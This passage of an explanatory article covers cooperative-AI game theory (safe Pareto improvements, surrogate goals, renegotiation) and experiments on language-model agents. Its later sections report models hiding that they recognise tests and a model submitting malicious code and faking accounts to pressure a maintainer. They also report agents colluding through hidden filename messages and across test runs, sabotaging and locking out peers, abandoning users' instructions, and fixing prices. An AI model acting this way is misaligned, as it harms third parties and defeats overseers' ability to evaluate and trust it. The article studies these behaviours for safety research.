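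The change can happen without anyone planning it. Kovařík considers a population in which more profitable strategies spread. Caravans that resist bandits replace those that give in, and the bandits take up farming if they can. This seems good, but the same process could drive out rangers who charge caravans for keeping monsters out of the forest. The caravans would then stop travelling, leaving both them and the rangers worse off.

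Kovařík guessed, with about 75% confidence, that safe Pareto improvements would "add up to normality", doing for AI systems roughly what contracts and partial openness already do for people.

Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew about the problem but granted that their paper gave it little space. He agreed that SPIs would be in trouble if people spent 20 years training their AI systems differently because they expected to use surrogate goals. But he thought the condition was realistic in some cases, such as when an agent changes its own goals immediately and makes all its later decisions with the new ones, or when an SPI applies to a single, isolated interaction.

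In Oesterheld's most concrete example, two people send lawyers to settle a dispute. Both agree by contract to pay their lawyers only according to the payoffs of the new game. If a client then begged the lawyer never to give in, the lawyer would lose money by obeying. Oesterheld admitted that a client could hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place. Kovařík suspected that people are better at choosing such lawyers than they realise, but agreed that the idea might work for rare, one-off disputes.

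The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether an SPI needs an agreement. A caravan could promise by itself to treat toy guns exactly like real ones. Bandits would then have no reason to bring real guns, and if they brought them anyway, the caravan would be no worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe SPIs that only one player has to adopt. In one of their examples, two robots share a resource, and the owner of one robot commits it to not stealing so that the other robot does not have to guard the resource.

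Kovařík answered that the caravan would still have a reason to become more stubborn. Shah replied that its owner should commit to preventing that, and could build a reputation for keeping the commitment. Bandits would then threaten that owner's caravans with toy guns and everyone else's with real ones.

Shah and Kovařík eventually traced their disagreement to what the caravan promises. If it promises only to respond to toy guns as it responds to real ones, it can keep that promise by resisting both. Shah had in mind a stronger promise, to resist only as often as the caravan would have if toy guns had never been an option. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem but had no idea how anyone could make such a promise credibly, because a world without SPIs might be so different. He thought the promise was more realistic for a single, dominant AI than for companies and governments that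 keep replacing their agents.

CLR has since taken up the objection. DiGiovanni describes two tests that an agent's demands might have to pass before others would agree to an SPI with it:

- Participation independence means that the agent makes the same demands as it would have if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

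An agent could satisfy participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not the other side joins, but have chosen that demand only because it expected the other side to join. Without that expectation, it would have demanded 50%. DiGiovanni cites Kovařík as a source for foreknowledge independence but says it is unclear whether agents need to satisfy it.

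### Beating the default

Oesterheld has raised another problem with his own theory, which he calls a gap in its justification. In the Demand Game, the SPI leaves both countries at least as well off as if they had told their commissions to play the original game. But Aliceland could instead order its commission to demand the desert every time, or to pursue some third set of payoffs. The argument compares the SPI only with the default of playing the original game, so it doesn't show that the SPI is better for Aliceland than these alternatives.

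One of Oesterheld's proposed solutions is for an agent to adopt its surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to make other commitments. By then, the agent would already care about the surrogate goal and have no reason to treat threats against that goal lightly. This also helps with Kovařík's objection, but it makes timing critical, because adopting a surrogate goal may be too late if the agent has already bound itself to a demand.

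### Agreeing on one improvement

Even players who all want an SPI may want different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. Kovařík illustrates it with two friends who each want to be "the cool guy" for the day. If one steps back, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get 0. They could replace the clash with a lottery that makes the first friend the cool guy with probability λ, for average payoffs of 3λ and 3(1 − λ). This is an SPI for any λ from 0 to 1, but the first friend wants a high λ and the second wants a low one. If they insist on incompatible values, they clash as before.

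An even split is the obvious answer here, but not in games where the players' positions differ. Oesterheld replied that the choice of SPI matters less in the kinds of games that inspired surrogate goals. In those games, any SPI that the players cannot improve further makes the worst outcome much less bad, so a player can accept the other side's choice and still gain a lot.

In a paper for the 2025 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé gave a fuller answer with what they call renegotiation. Each player submits a program that makes its usual demand. If the demands conflict and the other program also renegotiates, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the conflict, and the players can settle on one in both sets. A program offers the other player nothing better than that player would have got by giving in completely, so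 neither player gains by holding out.

Suppose one side demands 50% of a resource and the other demands 80%. The first side would get 20% if it gave in completely, and the second would get 50% if it did. Renegotiation can guarantee them these shares. The remaining 30% may still go to waste, but both sides avoid a destructive fight. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under certain conditions, each player prefers to take part and the players can agree on an SPI. Their result also applies to any original programs, which addresses the gap Oesterheld identified.

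DiGiovanni's agenda lists three assumptions behind the result: the players commit at the same time, they do not expect someone who refuses the SPI to bargain harder against those who accept it, and each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the argument may hold without simultaneous commitment.

The assumption about verification is the hardest to meet with neural networks, for the same reasons as in program games generally. The assumption about beliefs could fail if a player bargains harder with anyone known to use SPIs. DiGiovanni also reports that one of the paper's algorithms is open to exploitation because it offers its fallback unconditionally. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but CLR has not yet confirmed it formally.

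### How often do SPIs exist?

An SPI needs a better outcome to replace each bad one. In the Demand Game, the replacements come from options that the commissions would never have used. If a game has no such options, Oesterheld and Conitzer's method offers nothing beyond agreeing on a single outcome that is at least as good for everyone as any other.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) introduced another method, the token game, in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. Players first promise what they will do for each combination of meaningless symbols, then choose their symbols. Others can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises, which may be easier than inspecting an AI delegate's goals beforehand. However, the method still requires that better outcomes be available.

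*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) later added payments between the players. Its example is a game of Chicken, in which each player dares or swerves. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. She would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives her more.

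The players can still use this option in a promise. If they choose the symbols for "player 1 dares and player 2 swerves", player 2 promises to concede and player 1 promises to give her 3 of the 8 points. Player 1 then gets 5 and player 2 gets 3, instead of 5 and 1. With similar promises for the other outcomes, every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. A payoff of −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. Scaling and shifting the payoffs doesn't change the players' incentives, so they should choose among the symbols as they would have chosen among the original actions.

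Sauerberg and Oesterheld then measured how often different methods produce an SPI. They generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from 3 to 9 actions per player, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Token games with payments produced SPIs far more often than the older methods did, and the gains were larger. Letting players promise to destroy some of their own payoff also helped. This can make an SPI possible by keeping the new game's structure the same as the old one's. Payments improved token games much more than they improved the 2022 method of changing the delegates' goals.

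The rates also depend on how much the players assume about their delegates. For their main results, Sauerberg and Oesterheld ruled out an action only if a single other action always beats it. When they also ruled out actions that a random mixture of others always beats, SPIs became 11.3% to 53.4% more common in relative terms, depending on the method.

The comparison between methods is useful, but the rates are weak evidence about real disputes, whose payoffs are not random. For instance, a threat usually involves an action that hurts both sides, and random games are not especially likely to include such an action.

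Payments are the method that most often gives players an SPI to agree on, but they also make the SPI selection problem harder. For each game, Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked at how much each player would gain from the other's favorite SPI. Changing the delegates' goals tended to leave players with less to disagree about than the other methods did. Adding payments to any method tended to leave them with more to disagree about, because money can move gains from one player to the other.

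Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose a scheme that would make SPIs possible in almost any game that is not purely competitive. The players always choose the outcome with the highest total payoff and divide it so that each gets the payoff specified by the symbols. They sell in advance the right to any surplus to an outsider. In a symmetric version of Chicken, the surplus is 24 points if both players dare and zero otherwise. If each dares with probability 1/6, the right is worth 24 × 1/36, or 2/3 of a point, and the players can split the proceeds.

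The buyer profits when the players choose badly, so the buyer must have no influence over them. The players must also not make other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by binding themselves to be more aggressive. Kovařík saw a similar problem with the caravan. Both schemes work only if the players do not change how they bargain to take advantage of them.

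## Experiments on language models and what they can show

FOCAL's theorems are mostly about ideal players in small games. A sceptic can accept every proof and still doubt that the results apply to language models, which nobody designed to play like rational agents. Experiments on the models ought to help, but researchers also disagree about how much these experiments can show.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, an early funder of the lab, gave the sceptical case in November 2025 in an essay called *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. Toy experiments with current models, it argued, cannot provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It gave four reasons:

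- The scenarios are too simple. In more complex ones, researchers struggle to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just good at reasoning.
- Framing sways the models. A new story around the same payoffs can change what a model does, and models have probably met the classic games in their training data.
- The models are not very strategic. If a model cooperates only because it is bad at pursuing its goals, its cooperation is false reassurance.
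- Models may notice that they are in a test and behave differently.

This criticism addresses a whole style of research, not FOCAL in particular, and it comes from people close to the lab. The foundation thanks Oesterheld for comments on the essay, and its sources for the fourth point include a paper that Kovařík and Conitzer co-wrote.

The foundation proposes measuring single properties of agents and studying separately how each property affects interactions between agents. These properties include whether an agent keeps costly commitments, makes threats, follows a particular decision theory or looks for Pareto improvements. One of its examples of such work is the dataset of Newcomb-like questions that Oesterheld helped build. The proposal therefore changes only the kind of experiment and still uses the lab's concepts. The foundation admits that its approach could fail if researchers overlook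 or misdefine an important property, and it would still use simulated dilemmas to check predictions.

### Giving a model a surrogate goal

One experiment by researchers connected to the lab already comes close to this advice because it tests a single narrow property, whether a model can respond to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a harmful one. Oesterheld, Conitzer and three co-authors published it in April 2026 as *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They know of no earlier experimental work on surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk partly funded the research.

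The researchers prepared 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

The researchers tried three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, in which they trained the model further on examples of surrogate threats, using its answers to ordinary threats as the correct answers. The third calls the model separately to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the matching ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. In the final step the model sees only the translated threat, so it cannot reason that burnt money would not harm David.

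They measured the error as the average squared difference between the probabilities of giving in to the two threats. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning had the smallest error, the three-step method had a slightly larger one, and the simple prompt had a much larger one.

A surrogate goal should also leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, such as a bush fire, and measured how much each method changed the model's choices.

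| Method | Matching responses to the two threats | Change when no one is making a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | Over 10 points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. The other two methods had little or no effect on these scores. The researchers favour the three-step method.

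The experiments used old models. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and the others, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from the same period. Their early trials also support the foundation's complaint about weak strategists. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to ordinary ones. Other models seemed inclined never to give in, which would make a surrogate goal trivial to implement. The researchers rewrote their prompts to correct both problems, so they partly created the "normal" behaviour that the surrogate goal had to copy.

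A bigger gap is that the experiment had no threatener. The threats were fixed text, so the researchers did not test whether anyone would believe that the model cares about burnt money, even though they say surrogate goals work only if the other side believes this. The experiment also could not test Kovařík's objection that owners and threateners would change their behaviour.

The scenarios also let the model choose only whether to give in. A real David might answer the rumours with an advertising campaign. It is unclear what the equivalent response would be if the company burnt its money instead, which the researchers name as a problem for future work.

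### Comparing routes to cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, put models in direct contact with each other. Conitzer was one of two senior authors, and CAIF was among the funders. The paper appeared at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Six models made over 50,000 decisions in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player game about paying for a public good. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, then compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

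- With repetition, the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on.
- With mediation, players may hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public.
- With contracts, players agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

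Contracts and mediators can be simple. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, if a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 3 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. A mediator can get the same result by cooperating for both players if both delegate, and defecting for any player who delegates alone. In *CoopEval*, the models themselves proposed contracts and mediators and voted on them.

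Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates fully. They also simulated selection among the models, in which models that earned more became more common. They left reputation out of this simulation because their method does not work there.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | – |
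| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. Adding repetition, mediation or contracts made selection favour cooperation. This is encouraging, although the simulation only changed the mix of six fixed models and did not train any of them to earn more.

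Theory alone did not predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can sustain that outcome in equilibrium, provided further rounds are likely enough in the mechanisms that depend on them. But, as in program games, everyone defecting remains an equilibrium. The researchers write that the size of the differences surprised them.

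Some results conflict with the theory. The fuller version of reputation got the lower score, although it has the stronger guarantee. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, models with access to reputations tended to cooperate more when future rounds were less likely, even though they then had less to gain from a good reputation.

Tewolde suggests that a mechanism's effect may depend on how easily a model can see what it changes. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas a model has to interpret a record of past behaviour. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation, since under the reputation mechanism they expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies 58% of the time. Tewolde also warns that other versions of the same mechanisms could rank differently.

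Tewolde and colleagues tested neither program equilibrium nor safe Pareto improvements, and they leave games between readable programs to future work. Of the mechanisms they did test, mediation is the closest to program equilibrium, because a mediator that cooperates only if both players delegate works much like CliqueBot. However, the experimental set-up guaranteed that mediators and contracts would work as specified. Of the three mechanisms that worked well, only repetition needed no such guarantee, and much of the lab's theory is about doing without one.

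If Tewolde's explanation is right, safe Pareto improvements are less promising, at least for now, because an agent can't use one without understanding how it would have played a different game. DiGiovanni's experience with current models suggests the same conclusion.

*CoopEval* also supports some of the foundation's doubts. The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in training data.

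### Are the models still poor strategists?

Later evidence weakens the foundation's claim that models are not very strategic. In *CoopEval*, most of the models' written justifications appealed to their own payoffs and to equilibrium play, and every recent model defected almost all the time when no mechanism gave it a reason to cooperate. The exception was GPT-4o, which sometimes worked out which move was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

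*GENSTRAT* (2026), by Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, provides better evidence. Their system generates new betting games with hidden cards, so a model cannot have memorised the solution. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches across 50 games, and the researchers could calculate an exact equilibrium for 27 of the games.

These are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, a player who takes both seats equally often can at best break even, on average, against an equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models did so, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest models lost 0.88. For GPT-6 Astra, 99.1% of the decisions that the researchers could score were as good as any alternative against the equilibrium strategy.

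A model can break even with a perfect player without playing perfectly itself. Equilibrium play in these games often requires randomising, and the models typically did not randomise in the right way. The strongest models almost always gave the same answer to the same situation. An opponent could exploit this, but Shadarevian and colleagues estimate the gain at only about 0.06 chips per deal against the best models.

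Another of their tests is relevant to program games. They had three models write complete strategies for 20 of the games, then gave other models a step-by-step description of the strategy they would face. Players who saw the description earned 0.72 chips more per game than players who faced the same strategy without seeing it. On five games where the researchers could calculate the best possible reply, the frontier models' replies were about as good as the best one. So current models can read a strategy and exploit it, although the strategies in this test could not read the models.

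These results remove one reason for dismissing experiments on current models, but they do not show that the models would cooperate well. Players in the betting games have nothing to cooperate about. Each game also lasted only one deal, so a model had little chance to learn about its opponent, and Shadarevian and colleagues found that reasoning about the opponent did not yet help. The results do not address the problems that most concern FOCAL, such as which of several equilibria two agents will settle on.

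### Models that recognise a test

The worry about models noticing tests has become more serious. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A model's answers are therefore a poor guide to whether it has noticed a test.

Newer models also seem to act on what they notice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

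A payoff table with an instruction to maximise points looks much like a test. Models that cooperate there may not cooperate when they manage someone's money. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, as an incident at AISI shows. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

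Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

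The incident also complicates one of FOCAL's ideas. In the trust game, an agent that might be in a simulation has a reason to behave well, but Mythos 5 took the idea that it was in a simulation as permission to attack. This does not refute the theory, because a cybersecurity test does not reward restraint as the trust game does. It does suggest, though, that doubt about whether a situation is real will not make a model behave well unless the model also sees what it would gain by doing so.

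### The incidents of 2026

Another test of the theory is whether it addresses failures that have already happened. Anderson's post *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which CAIF published in August 2026, examines the AISI incident and two others. In one, OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to attack the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In the other, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents.

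Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Anderson counts the OpenAI and AISI incidents as collusion, because agents that should have been independent worked together. OpenAI's agents used filenames to build a hidden message board, shared attack methods on it, and reasoned that they should continue because their peers were. At AISI, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

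Neither program equilibrium nor safe Pareto improvements would have prevented any of this. Both are meant for agents whose interests conflict, and OpenAI's agents were all seeking the answers to the same test. In the espionage campaign, people misused AI. A theory of when agents can collude, such as the one Duclaux and colleagues are developing, is more relevant. But Anderson explains the spread of bad behaviour mainly by agents copying and deferring to each other, and OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent contributed to this. Neither explanation requires the strategic reasoning that game theory describes.

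Anderson's broadest lesson is that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. This agrees with the lab's 2023 agenda and was also the point of the Traveler's Dilemma example. Anderson also warns against treating collusion as the only danger, because training agents to compete could produce conflict instead.

Conflict of this kind has appeared in experiments. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and began to kill each other's processes and plant malware. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce,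 though sometimes only after one agent had won by force and then undone its takeover.

In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their programs, and the losers gave way. This resembles a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), since a harmless contest replaces a destructive one. A version of the SPI selection problem also arose when one agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. But the agreement was not a true SPI, because the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions and nothing guaranteed that those users did at least as well as they would have in the fight.

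Being alike did not reliably help the agents either. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. In the theory of similarity-based cooperation, near-copies can do better, but only if they take their similarity into account when they choose.

Anthropic concludes that coordination does not emerge naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent separately. It counts mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for self-interested players, among the open problems. FOCAL has argued much the same since 2023. Anthropic's experiments therefore support FOCAL's choice of problem more than its particular solutions.

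Experiments also show agents cooperating when they are supposed to compete. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without one, by watching public listings.

Better cooperation among AI systems can harm people outside the group, as price-fixing harms customers. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise caution in using their results. Tewolde adds that evaluations should identify who benefits and who loses, and is now studying whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without making collusion easier.
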